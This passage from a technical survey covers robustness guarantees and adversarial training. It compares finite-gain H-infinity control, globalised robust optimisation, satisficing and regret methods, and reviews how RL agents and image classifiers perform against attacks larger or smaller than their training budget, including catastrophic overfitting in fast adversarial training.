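Control engineers have a long tradition of guarantees with no edge at all. H-infinity control limits the ratio of cost to disturbance instead of the cost at one size of disturbance. *Off-policy reinforcement learning for H∞ control design* (2013) gives the condition for a system with performance output z, control signal u and external disturbance w:

$$\int_0^\infty \big(\|z\|^2 + \|u\|_R^2\big)\,dt \;\le\; g^2 \int_0^\infty \|w\|^2\,dt$$

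The subscript R weights control effort, and g is the gain. The inequality must hold for every disturbance with finite total energy, which means the integral on the right is finite. Doubling the size of a disturbance quadruples the bound, and the inequality sets no maximum disturbance size ε.

*Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (Guo and Hu, 2022) studies the linear version in discrete time. The next state is Ax + Bu + w, the system starts at rest, and the penalty at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Guo and Hu limit the total size of the disturbance w to 1 and remark that any other limit would make no technical difference.

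A cart on a track shows why. Its next position is its current position x plus the action u plus a shove w, and each step adds a penalty of x² + u². The policy u = −x cancels the whole offset at once, so each shove adds w² for the displacement and w² for the correction, and the total penalty is exactly twice the energy of the shoves (the sum of w²). A gentler policy, u = −x/2, lets a long series of shoves in one direction build up, and its total penalty can approach five times the energy. At a total energy of 1 the two worst cases are 2 and 5, and at 100 they are 200 and 500. Scaling the shoves scales every position and action by the same factor, so the policy that is best against small disturbances is also best against large ones, whatever energy budget was used in training.

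All of this depends on the system responding linearly. Suppose the cart's motor can move it by at most 1 unit per step. A shove of 100 then takes 100 steps to undo, at a total cost of 338,450, about 34 times the energy of the shove, compared with 2 times for the unlimited motor. The ratio keeps rising with larger shoves, so this cart has no finite gain over all disturbances. The balancing robot has the same problem, because past a certain tilt its motors can't deliver enough torque to bring it upright.

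The guarantee also covers only disturbances w to the dynamics. These formulations assume that the policy receives the true state, so a finite gain from w to cost does not protect against false sensor readings.

### Limits on how fast the cost may grow

A larger uncertainty set extends the guarantee to more perturbations, but it can make the solution too conservative. Kurtz and van Parys illustrate this with a company that has to place a hub to serve customers whose locations it can only predict. If the set is large enough, the robust hub sits at the centre of the whole region, whatever the prediction. The agent that stayed away from its goal in the grid world of Schott and colleagues had the same problem.

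Several methods from operations research keep the training set unchanged and limit how quickly performance degrades outside it. They deal with worst-case cost as a function of error size. For a policy, this function is its robustness profile, the curve of return against attack strength. Ordinary robust optimisation minimises the worst-case cost at a single error size.

The table compares two decisions, C and D. C has a loss of 1 for errors up to size 1, and beyond that its loss rises by 10 per unit of error. D has a loss of 1.2 plus 0.5 per unit of error. Each decision's regret is its loss minus the lower of the two losses at that error size.

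| Error size | Cost of C | Cost of D | Regret of C | Regret of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1.25 | 3.5 | 1.825 | 1.675 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.95 | 4.05 | 0 |

A designer who optimises for errors up to 1 picks C, because its cost is 1 and D's is 1.7. If the error is 1.5, C's cost is three times D's.

**Globalised robust counterparts.** Ghosh, Sharma and Shukla (2019), in *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games*, explain the idea, which they take from earlier work on robust optimisation. The designer keeps the uncertainty set Z but adds a requirement for every physically possible parameter p outside it:

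$$f(x,p) \;\le\; t + k\cdot\mathrm{dist}(p,Z)$$

Here f(x, p) is the cost of decision x, t is the cost limit, and k is the violation allowed per unit of distance from the set. Inside Z the distance is zero, so the ordinary robust constraint applies. If the designer in the example keeps errors up to 1 as Z, considers errors up to 1.5 possible, and allows k = 1, D can meet a cost limit of 1.7, while C needs one of 5.5. At k = 10, C meets a limit of 1 and is the better choice again. The choice of k reflects how much the designer cares about what happens outside the set. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) applies the same method to a set of probability distributions rather than parameters, and tests it on choosing an investment portfolio.

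**Robust satisficing.** This method drops the set. The designer names an acceptable cost τ, and the program looks for the decision with the smallest slope k such that

$$f(x,p) \;\le\; \tau + k\,d(p_0,p) \quad \text{for all } p$$

where p₀ is the predicted parameter and d measures how wrong the prediction was. With a target of 1.2 and errors up to 1.5, D needs a slope of 0.5 and C a slope of 3.2, so the program picks D. With a target of 1, D fails even when the prediction is perfect, which leaves C.

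*Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) uses a version in which p is the unknown distribution that generated the data and p₀ is the distribution of the samples. In its simplest form, the chance that the true expected cost exceeds τ + kr is at most the chance that the two distributions lie more than r apart. For data without heavy tails, that chance falls exponentially as r grows. The guarantee holds for every r at once, whereas robust optimisation gives a guarantee at one radius. The model also allows a power of the distance on the right-hand side. When the distance is squared and the target is zero, the constraint has the same form as the finite-gain inequality.

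A small slope isn't always possible. Kurtz and van Parys point out that with a penalty proportional to distance, satisficing has a solution only if the best achievable worst-case cost grows at most linearly with the error. The hub problem, where customers' dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from the hub, has no solution if customers can be arbitrarily far away.

**Globalised adversarial regret.** Kurtz and van Parys propose measuring a decision against the best that anyone could have done at each error size. Let P_r be the set of parameters within distance r of the prediction. The adversarial regret of decision x is

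$$A(x,r) = \max_{p \in P_r} f(x,p) \;-\; \min_{x'} \max_{p \in P_r} f(x',p)$$

The second term is the cost of an ideal robust decision made knowing r. Globalised adversarial regret optimisation (GARO) finds the decision x with the smallest a such that A(x, r) ≤ a·φ(r) for every r in a chosen range. A constant rate function φ limits the regret in absolute terms, while a φ equal to the ideal cost limits it as a percentage of that cost.

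In the example, with errors up to 1.5 and a constant rate, the maximum regret is 4.05 for C and 0.7 for D, so GARO picks D. If errors can't exceed 1.1, C's maximum regret is 0.25 and GARO picks C. The designer therefore still has to specify an upper bound on the error, but no longer has to guess its actual size.

Ordinary regret compares a decision with the best one for the actual p, even when p is favourable. Minimising it can therefore favour optimistic decisions. In one hub problem, the location with the lowest ordinary regret had a higher worst-case cost than the purely nominal location at every error size. Adversarial regret avoids this because both of its terms use the worst p within r.

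### When satisficing is robust optimisation in disguise

Kurtz and van Parys argue that satisficing usually adds less than it appears to. They prove that some optimal satisficing decision is also an optimal robust decision for an ordinary uncertainty set of some radius. Naming a target cost is then an indirect way of choosing a radius. Their theorem requires that

- the possible decisions and the possible parameters each form a compact convex set (closed, bounded and without dents or holes);
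- the cost is continuous, convex in the decision and concave in the parameters;
- the distance from the prediction is a convex function with no upward jumps in the limit (lower semicontinuous);
- the satisficing problem has a solution, and the target lies between the best cost under a perfect prediction and the best worst-case cost over all parameters.

The set of parameters must also admit a continuous, strictly convex function, which it always does in finite dimensions. If the cost is strictly concave in the parameters, the conclusion covers the satisficing solution itself, whereas the general theorem only establishes that one such solution exists.

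Intuitively, under these conditions the curve of worst-case cost against error size bends downwards. A straight ceiling resting on such a curve touches it at a particular radius, and lowering the ceiling's slope amounts to lowering the cost at that radius. The conclusion also happens to hold for C and D, although they don't satisfy the conditions, since two separate options don't form a convex set and C's cost bends upwards. Robust optimisation with a radius of 1.1 gives worst-case costs of 2 for C and 1.75 for D, so it picks D, as satisficing did.

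In the hub problem, GARO chose a location that robust optimization does not produce at any radius, and its maximum adversarial regret was lower than that of the nominal, robust, regret-based and satisficing locations. Kurtz and van Parys don't guarantee that the regret will be small in other problems. If the optimal a is large, no single decision stays close to the ideal across the whole range.

Deep policies do not satisfy the conditions of the satisficing theorem, because their expected cost is not convex in the network's weights and their loss is not generally concave in the perturbation. Training for the smallest slope could therefore produce a different policy from adversarial training at another budget, but the theorem does not establish whether it does.

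### Use with deep policies

Finite-gain control has come closest to deep reinforcement learning in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), which includes a gain bound for systems with linear dynamics. The method first finds a linear controller and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must shrink as the system settles, and then restricts a neural policy to actions that satisfy the same condition. The network can be arbitrarily complex, but the guarantee depends on a linear model of the system.

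Without such a model, the guarantee is harder to obtain. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trains a second network to choose disturbances that raise the cost minus a term that grows with their size, and learns the Lyapunov function from data. The stability result assumes an inequality that the algorithm encourages through a penalty averaged over recorded transitions, so states that the data doesn't cover can violate the inequality without affecting the penalty. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) also replaces the exact H-infinity problem with an approximation that a deep policy can learn, and applies it to a four-rotor drone.

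Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, train directly on the ratio of accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. Their method, CoDRA, takes the logarithm of this ratio, so the attacker's learning signal is the percentage gain in cost minus the percentage growth in squared disturbance. Doubling every disturbance quadruples its squared size, so the attacker gains nothing if the cost also quadruples. This keeps the attacker from overwhelming the policy early in training, which often happens when stronger disturbances aren't penalized.

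The ratio changes the policy's own objective much less. For a fixed attacker, the policy's update points in the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training and differs only in step size. The policy never receives a direct reward for a gentler slope. Lee and Lee also state that they measure the ratio against the one attacker present in training, not the worst possible disturbance, and that it is not a formal H-infinity guarantee.

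CoDRA's test results are nevertheless encouraging. On a simulated double pendulum, it had the lowest cost of the compared methods at every force level, including one beyond the range the attacker could use in training. It also had the lowest cost in 8 of 9 combinations of altered masses, although the attacker had only applied forces in training. On an easier single pendulum, where falling doesn't end the episode, its advantage was smaller. Results on two pendulums are weak evidence about robots with many joints.

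The methods that limit growth outside a set mostly cover problems with convex costs or finitely many states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) collects the theory of decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities, but only for finitely many states and actions and a given uncertainty set. Ghosh and colleagues extend the analysis beyond the set in a game between an attacker and a detection system on a wireless sensor network, and prove that an equilibrium exists when the players have finitely many actions. However, the distance term in their printed definition has the opposite sign from the usual counterpart, which makes the requirement stricter outside the set instead of looser. The existence proof uses this version, while the form they derive for computation has the usual sign.

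Applying GARO to a deep policy would take a lot of computation because of its benchmark. Outside special cases, Kurtz and van Parys replace the range of error sizes with a grid and solve one ordinary robust problem at each grid point to find the ideal cost. In reinforcement learning, solving each problem would take a full run of adversarial training, so ten attack strengths would require ten runs before work on the final policy began. The benchmark would also be unreliable, because adversarial training seldom finds the best policy for its budget. A poor benchmark policy has too high a cost, which makes the regret of the policy under test look smaller than it is.

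## Attacks larger or smaller than those used in training

Most of the bounds above are too loose to predict how a deep policy behaves just outside its training range, so the evidence has to come from tests. The simplest test uses the same type of attack as in training and changes only its size.

### Agents trained at one magnitude

Schott and colleagues ran a direct version of this test on HalfCheetah. They started from an agent that had learned to run over 20 million steps with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) together with a Q-function (the critic). They then continued training copies of this agent under attack, each at a single magnitude η. The attack shifts the observation x in the direction that most lowers the critic's estimate q of the chosen action μ(x):

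$$x' = x - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\, q(\bar{x}, \mu(x))}{\|\nabla_x\, q(\bar{x}, \mu(x))\|_2}$$

The gradient treats x̄, the critic's copy of the observation, as a constant, so the attack works only through the action. The division gives every perturbation an l2 length of exactly η. The tests used magnitudes of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

Each agent did well at the attack magnitude it had trained on, but its robustness transferred poorly to much smaller or larger ones. The same pattern appeared with two other attacks, one of which shifts the observation in a random direction. At some magnitudes, the agents trained on them slightly outperformed the paper's proposed adaptive method, but they did worse than it under stronger attacks or no attack. The paper plots the returns but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of these differences is hard to state exactly.

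These agents probably do poorly under weaker attacks because they trained only on perturbations from the surface of the ball, and a policy can come to rely on the perturbations' exact length. For example, if an attacker always lowers the balancing robot's tilt reading by half a degree, the policy can learn to add half a degree. That correction causes a half-degree error if the attack stops and leaves a half-degree error if the attack doubles.

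A policy can't subtract a shift in a random direction, but it can respond less strongly to every reading. Suppose a robot's true tilt varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ corrupts the reading. The best linear estimate of the tilt multiplies the reading by 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.8 for σ = 0.5. If the noise actually has a standard deviation of s, the estimate tuned to σ = 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.64s². At s = 0.5 the error is 0.20, the lowest possible for a linear estimate. With no noise it is 0.04, while the raw reading would have no error. At s = 1 it is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for an estimate tuned to that noise. Schott and colleagues did not test either mechanism, but both would produce agents that do worse under attacks larger or smaller than those used in training.

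The experiment covers one environment, one learning algorithm and three random seeds per setting. Even if two training methods were equally good, there would be a one in ten chance that all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other. Testing the same three agents at six magnitudes adds detail to the curve but no independent runs. The result is also specific to training with attacks of a fixed size. Most adversarial training allows attacks of any size up to the budget, and there is little reason to expect policies trained this way to share the weakness to small attacks.

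### Atari and MuJoCo agents beyond their budget

Oikarinen and colleagues had earlier tested agents of this more usual kind. Their Atari agents were trained against perturbations of up to 1/255, then tested with a ten-step PGD attack on every frame, using perturbations up to five times as large. The table shows mean scores over 20 runs for their RADIAL-DQN and for SA-DQN, the penalty method of Zhang and colleagues.

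| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
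| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

At three times the training budget, only the two RoadRunner agents lost much of their score, and RADIAL-DQN lost just 11%. At five times the budget, the results ranged from no loss to nearly total failure.

In Pong, certificates at the training budget of 1/255 did not predict which policy would hold up better under a larger attack. Computed bounds proved that no perturbation within that budget could change SA-DQN's action at any step of the test, but they proved this for RADIAL-DQN at only 89% of steps. At 5/255, SA-DQN lost almost every rally and RADIAL-DQN lost none.

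A difference in the two loss functions may explain part of this. SA-DQN requires the preferred action to keep only a small, fixed lead in Q-value, whereas RADIAL-DQN's loss reaches zero only when that action keeps at least half of its original lead over every worse action. If the lead shrinks at a steady rate as the perturbation grows, an agent that meets RADIAL-DQN's condition at 1/255 keeps its action until at least 2/255. The computed bounds usually overstate how fast the lead shrinks, so the agent can often withstand even larger perturbations.

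Some of the robustness beyond the training budget may come from the network and the learning algorithm rather than adversarial training. Among undefended agents in Pong, a standard DQN lost every point at 1/255, but one trained with A3C still scored a perfect 21 at 3/255 and fell to −17.9 at 5/255, much like SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that A3C's pooling layers filter out many small changes to the image, and that its more random training prepares it for occasional wrong actions.

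All these scores are probably too high, because the attack is weak. PGD here tries to change the agent's action without considering how much the new action reduces the reward. In a few cases the score rose slightly as the attack grew, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as a sign that the attack is weak. They also computed a "greedy worst-case reward", which uses output bounds to list the actions an attacker might induce at each step and then takes the worst of them. For SA-DQN in RoadRunner at 1/255, this figure was 0, compared with 44,300 under PGD. The measure can be too pessimistic, since loose bounds include actions that no real perturbation would cause, but a gap this wide leaves the agent's true robustness very uncertain. They report it only at 1/255, so the evidence at 3/255 and 5/255 comes only from PGD.

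In MuJoCo the declines were milder. The Walker2d and Hopper agents trained with a perturbation budget of 0.075, and the tests used budgets of up to 0.15 with an attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO had a return of 5,252 without attack, 4,475 at the training budget and 3,895 at twice that budget. On Hopper its return fell from 3,738 to 3,252 and then 2,499, which is 67% of its return without attack. At 0.15, SA-PPO kept 63% of its return without attack on Hopper and 97% on Walker2d. Its Walker2d return was higher at 0.15 than at 0.075 (3,652 compared with 3,264), but the standard errors were above 200, so this may be chance. Undefended PPO kept 18% on Walker2d and 35% on Hopper at 0.15.

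### Classifiers on both sides of the budget

Image classifiers allow a closer look at what happens near the training budget, because each test covers thousands of images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy was 84.8% on clean images and, under AutoAttack, fell to 65.2% at 4/255, 53.3% at 6/255 and 41.6% at 8/255, a loss of about five or six percentage points per grey level (1/255). The CIFAR-10 classifier of Dai and colleagues, also trained at 8/255, lost about five points per level between 8/255 and 12/255. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but nothing in the figures suggests a sudden drop in accuracy at the training budget.

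In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) studied a different attack, the universal perturbation. This is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image, here to make the classifier give one chosen answer. They found that such patterns concentrate a network's deeper activations on a few features. Their defence fine-tunes an existing network on images altered by up to 10/255 to have the same effect, and it needs no universal perturbations for training.

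They then tested a repaired ImageNet classifier with patterns of three sizes. At 15/255, which is 1.5 times the fine-tuning budget, the repair cut the attack's success rate from 91.3% to 11.5%. This rate counts only the cases where the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer and leaves out all other mistakes. The repaired network's accuracy under attack was 69.9% at 5/255, 61.7% at 10/255 and 36.4% at 15/255. The defence still helped a great deal beyond its budget, since the original network's accuracy at 15/255 was only 2.7%, but the repaired network misclassified almost two thirds of the images at that size.

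The patterns in this test also came from the original network, before the repair. When Sun and colleagues computed new patterns against the repaired network, using the settings of the original 10/255 attack, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 11.5%. The old patterns had reached the same rate at 15/255. Across six repaired networks, the new patterns succeeded 23.6% of the time on average and 40.9% in the worst case. An adaptive attack at 15/255 would presumably do more damage than the attacks in either test.

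### Training at a slightly larger radius

A designer who expects attacks of a certain size can also train at a larger radius. Training then covers the expected attacks, but that alone does not make the larger radius a good choice, because the source risk rises with it.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at perturbation sizes of 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. They trained networks both on the standard data alone and with 500,000 additional images.

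| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Clean, extra images | At 8/255, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 90.9% | 58.4% |
| Standard, 8.8/255 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 58.7% |
| Standard, 9.6/255 | 83.6% | 51.8% | 89.4% | 58.8% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.7% | 51.9% | 88.4% | 59.5% |

The gain from the largest radius was 1.0 percentage point without the extra images and 0.4 points with them. Ten runs of the 8/255 baseline varied by about 0.2 points in each case, so the first gain is probably real and the second could easily be noise.

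The distinction between the sample gap and the threat-model gap may explain these results. Adversarial training widens the margins of the images it trains on, but margins on new images tend to be smaller. A network that barely withstands 8/255 on its training images will therefore fail on many new ones. Training at 9.6/255 and testing at 8/255 makes the threat-model gap negative, which offsets some of the sample gap. Extra data shrinks the sample gap, leaving less to offset, which fits the smaller gain.

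TRADES, the last row of the table, did not benefit in the same way. It is a variant of adversarial training that adds two terms:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{KL}\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

The first term of the TRADES loss rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, and β sets its weight. Gowal and colleagues observed no similar improvement from using a larger radius with TRADES, though they give no figures. They suggest that TRADES already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy, which a larger radius also shifts. A designer using TRADES can raise β instead of the radius.

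Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to train at a larger budget. In the version they use for training, Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation limits the average perturbation over the whole dataset instead of each one separately, so an attacker with an average budget of 8/255 could move half the images by 16/255 and leave the rest alone. Liu and colleagues add a second budget, γ, that lets the attacker give some examples more weight than others. This accounts for the fact that a training set is only a sample. Let 𝓛 be the worst-case training loss under both budgets. They prove that

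$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, z')\Big] \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon+\sigma,\,\gamma}(\theta)$$

holds for all network parameters θ at once, with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-n\gamma}\,(4/\delta)^{m}$$

The left side of the inequality is the true risk on new data under attacks of size ε, and n is the number of training examples. The extra budget σ covers the distance from the training data to new data, and ε covers the attack that follows, so the two are added. δ shrinks as σ does, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible data. Setting σ close to zero makes m so large that the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

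In practice, the theorem guarantees nothing for a dataset like CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training images and the paper's default γ of 0.1, nγ is 5,000, and the probability is above zero only if m × ln(4/δ) is below that. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 26 independent directions. Even if two balls were enough for each direction, m would be 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on risk, so it shows that a low training loss at ε + σ is enough for robustness at ε, but not that training at ε must fall short.

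Their experiment does not settle the matter either. They kept the training budget at 8/255, reduced the test budget to 6/255 and 4/255, and regard the results as support for the theorem. But accuracy rose for every method, as it would under any weaker attack, and their own method's lead over standard adversarial training shrank from 2.4 percentage points at 8/255 to 0.6 at 4/255. The comparison by Gowal and colleagues is more relevant because it varied the training radius and held the test fixed, and it supports only a modest gain.

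### The price of an over-large budget

In the same experiments, increasing the radius by a fifth lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 90.9% to 89.4%, when the extra images were used. Without them there was no clear trend, since the baseline varied by 1.2 points between runs. At much larger radii a different problem arises, because the training set begins to include perturbations that change the correct answer, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with handwritten digits.

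HalfCheetah is the clearest example of the drawback for a policy. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their robust HalfCheetah agents on perturbations of size 0.15 and tested them at that size and below.

| HalfCheetah agent | No attack | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

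An undefended PPO agent had the highest return under attacks up to half the size used in training, but by far the lowest at the full size of 0.15. If a fraction q of episodes faces the full attack and the rest face none, the average return is 5,566 − 4,082q for PPO and 4,724 − 716q for RADIAL-PPO, so RADIAL-PPO does better only when more than a quarter of episodes are attacked. SA-PPO's return barely changes at any of these attack sizes, but its return without attacks is a quarter lower than PPO's.

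Robust training doesn't always reduce nominal performance. Without attack, both robust agents had higher returns than plain PPO on Walker2d and Hopper, and RADIAL-DQN matched or beat the standard DQN in three of the four Atari games. It is unclear why HalfCheetah differs.

A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the rewards it collects, so it learns nothing from an attack that makes the task unsolvable. Classifiers don't face this risk because they receive the correct label for every training image, however badly an attack has distorted it. The reward-preserving method of Schott and colleagues is meant to avoid unsolvable tasks, but it worked best when it occasionally allowed magnitudes of up to 0.5 in training, even though the tests stopped at 0.2.

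### Gradual and abrupt decline

Classifier accuracy declined gradually in these tests, at a similar rate above and below the training budget. One would expect this when margins vary widely between images, because each extra grey level of perturbation causes new errors only on the images whose margins it reaches.

Performance declined gradually in some tasks and abruptly in others. SA-DQN kept 91% of its BankHeist score at five times its training budget, but in Pong it went from a perfect score at 3/255 to losing about 94% of rallies at 5/255. The method and budgets were the same in both games, so the task must matter. RADIAL-DQN did not lose a point in Pong at the same budgets, so the training method matters too.

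The earlier example of policies A and B suggests two likely causes. Errors accumulate over an episode, and returning the ball in Pong takes many suitable movements in a row. The margins along the agent's path may also be similar in size, as policy A's are. None of these studies measured how margins are distributed over the states an agent visits, so this explanation is a guess.

The MuJoCo results do not fit the simpler explanation that decline is abrupt in tasks where one mistake ends the episode. A fall ends the episode in Hopper, yet undefended PPO's return there declined steadily, from 2,741 to 2,034, 1,524 and 970, as the budget rose to 0.0375, 0.075 and 0.15. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, yet PPO's return there dropped by 71% when the budget doubled from 0.075 to 0.15.

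The tests also don't show exactly how large a perturbation must be before performance collapses. They go from 3/255 to 5/255 without testing 4/255, and a learned attacker such as PA-AD could cause the same collapse with smaller perturbations.

An abrupt decline would do less harm if the system could detect its likely errors and hand control to a fallback. Adversarial training does not reliably provide this ability. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared a wide range of adversarially trained classifiers and found that several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the classifier's uncertainty scores worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. A rule that rejects uncertain answers would then let more of the errors through.

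## Training across a range of attack strengths

A designer who doesn't know how strong an attack will be could train the policy at the largest strength it might face. In theory this also covers weaker attacks, but training at a large strength often fails. Most alternatives vary the attack's strength during training.

### Training at the largest expected strength

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) took an ordinary DQN on each of four Atari games, trained it further against attacks of a single fixed strength, and repeated this for many strengths. Training against weak attacks gave poor protection against stronger ones, while training against strong attacks was less stable and protected the agent only slightly better. In BankHeist, their best agent of this kind scored 1,271 without attack, 129 under attacks of strength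 5/255, and 6 at 10/255.

If the attacker interferes while the agent is gathering experience, a strong attack can also remove the signal the agent learns from. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, studied attacks in which the simulator executes a mixture of the agent's action a and an attacker's action ā:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,\bar{a}$$

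When the attack strength ε was fixed at 0.2 during training, return in the training environment fell sharply on Hopper and HalfCheetah. With ε at 0.01, it stayed close to the return of an agent trained without attacks. But in most tasks, agents trained with the stronger attack kept more of their return when the robot's mass changed.

An agent that does keep learning may become too cautious, like the grid-world agent that stayed away from its goal.

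Classifiers can't lose their training signal in this way, but large perturbation budgets still cause problems for them. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks at either 8/255 or 16/255 and attacked each network at both sizes.

| Method | Training size | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
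| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Doubling the perturbation budget for PGD training raised accuracy by 11 percentage points at 16/255 but lowered it by 16 points on clean images. The same change lowered TRADES's accuracy everywhere, even at 16/255. AWP, a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, showed the same pattern. One reason is that some images at 16/255 already look partly like another class, such as a frog that has begun to resemble a deer.

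### Catastrophic overfitting

"Fast" adversarial training saves compute by replacing PGD with a single-step attack such as FGSM, but this adds a risk called catastrophic overfitting. The network can suddenly become very accurate under the single-step attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed during FGSM training. Its accuracy under single-step attacks was 38% at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255, but under PGD it was below 0.2% at all three sizes. The single-step attack did less damage at 5/255 than at 3/255, which could not happen if it found the worst perturbation within each limit.

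The odd profile comes from the fixed length of the jump. The network can satisfy its training objective by lowering the loss around the points where the jumps land, without lowering it between those points and the original image. Along the direction of the jump, the loss then rises just beyond the original image and falls again further out. PGD moves in small steps, so it can stop where the loss is high. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting. The HalfCheetah agents that did well only near their own training magnitude had a related but much milder weakness.

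The risk grows with the perturbation size used in training. The next table gives accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack for four fast adversarial training methods, each used at four perturbation sizes. The figures are consistent with testing each model at the same perturbation size it was trained on.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
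| MultiGrad | 66.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |

Between 8/255 and 12/255, ATAS lost 30 percentage points of robust accuracy. The other three methods lost 7 to 11, which is roughly the drop expected from a stronger attack alone, so about 20 points of the ATAS decline probably come from overfitting. Its results at 12/255 also varied by about 10 points between runs. The decline barely showed in clean accuracy, which fell from 87.3% to 86.9%. A method that works at one perturbation budget can still fail at the next, as MultiGrad did when it performed well at 12/255 but failed completely at 16/255.

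The methods that held up at 12/255 avoid the fixed jump in different ways. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the budget, then makes a jump of the full budget without clipping the result to the budget, so its training images can differ from the originals by up to three times the budget. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starting points and changes only the pixels on which all three agree. SORA adjusts the length of the jump during training.

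CIFAR-10 is also a fairly easy test. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, N-FGSM was 1.9% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 35.5% for SORA. Each method used the same hyperparameters on every dataset. Other settings raised N-FGSM's accuracy on PathMNIST considerably, but the best setting for PathMNIST lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, but Wu and Vorobeychik found a similar problem with policies. In the video game FruitBot, the single-jump attack sometimes stopped hurting the agent while PGD still did. Further training on these ineffective examples made the agent less robust, so they ended training when the attack stopped working. In the game Jumper, the single-jump attack did not work for training at all, so they switched to ten-step PGD.

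### Random strengths

The simplest way to avoid training at a fixed strength is to draw each perturbation's magnitude at random between zero and some maximum. The policy then can't rely on every perturbation having the same magnitude, and it also trains against weak attacks. In Schott and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, agents trained with uniformly drawn magnitudes were robust over a wider range than agents trained at one magnitude.

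Uniform sampling optimises an average over the range, which is a different goal from protection against the worst case. The earlier example of a noisy tilt sensor makes the difference concrete. If the noise has a standard deviation of s and the policy multiplies each reading by k, the mean squared error is

$$(1-k)^2 + k^2 s^2$$

Training at s = 1 gives a multiplier of k = 0.5. If s varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of s² is 1/3, and the best single multiplier is k = 0.75.

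| Training noise | Multiplier | Error at s = 0 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 1 | At s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
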